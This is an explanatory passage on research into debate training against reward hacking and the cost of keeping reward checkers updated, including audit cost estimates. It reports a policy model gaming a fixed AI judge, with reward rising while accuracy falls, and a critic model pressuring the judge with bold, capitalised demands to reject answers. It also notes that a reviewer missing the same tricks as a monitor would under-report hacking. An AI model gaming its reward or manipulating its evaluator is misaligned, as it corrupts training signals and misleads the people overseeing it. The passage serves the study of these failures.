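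A critic helps a judge only if it knows something the judge does not. In experiments with code and logic problems, *When does debate help a weak judge* found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, which stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, an error that a policy can exploit.

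Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether this benefit persists through training. Their policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. As Alice, the policy solved a math problem, and as Bob, it criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes that it was right, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, not for training.

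Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the peak without Bob. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. The policy exploited an even weaker judge sooner, but letting Alice reply to the criticism compensated for this.

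Bob also tried to exploit the judge. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe messages in bold type and capital letters insisting that the judge must reject Alice's solution. In preliminary runs when Bob's messages had no length limit, he won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited him to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

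Debate needs no trusted labels during training, but it takes more computation. Only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, and the researchers had to use a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable. In similar experiments, another team found that accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge more. The tasks were math problems with known answers. On open-ended tasks, it would be harder to tell whether Bob was exposing Alice's mistakes or only sounding convincing.

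### The cost of keeping a checker up to date

The Qwen Team concludes from its experiments that a reward source must keep changing as the policy improves. Its coding results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the team only compared a run that had a regularly updated monitor with a run that had no monitor. A third run, with a monitor that kept its original list of patterns, would show how much the updates contributed.

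The retrained judges provide better evidence, because new tricks worked after the old ones had stopped working. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also expect strong training to find flaws in any fixed reward source unless something counteracts it. In their own experiment, however, the judge stayed fixed. Bob and Alice were the same model, so training changed both, and Bob's criticism could improve along with Alice's solutions. A fixed check may be enough for tasks with a complete specification, such as removing duplicates from a list.

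When a checker needs updates, their cost is part of the price of the reward signal. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 20 stretches and audits 299 accepted answers after each, looking for tricks that appear in at least 1% of them. At $10 per audit, this costs $59,800. If the run uses 256,000 scores, the audits add about 23 cents to each, which is far more than the 0.04 cents a score costs from a cheap judge but less than the price of a human preference. Repairing the checker costs extra, and so does making sure the repairs haven't caused it to reject good work.

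An AI reviewer makes the audits much cheaper. If an attempt contains 100,000 tokens, reading it with GPT-5.6 Sol costs 50 cents, so the same audits cost about $3,000, or 1.2 cents per score. But this works only if the reviewer can detect new tricks. If it misses the same tricks as the monitor, both will report less and less hacking while the policy continues to hack.
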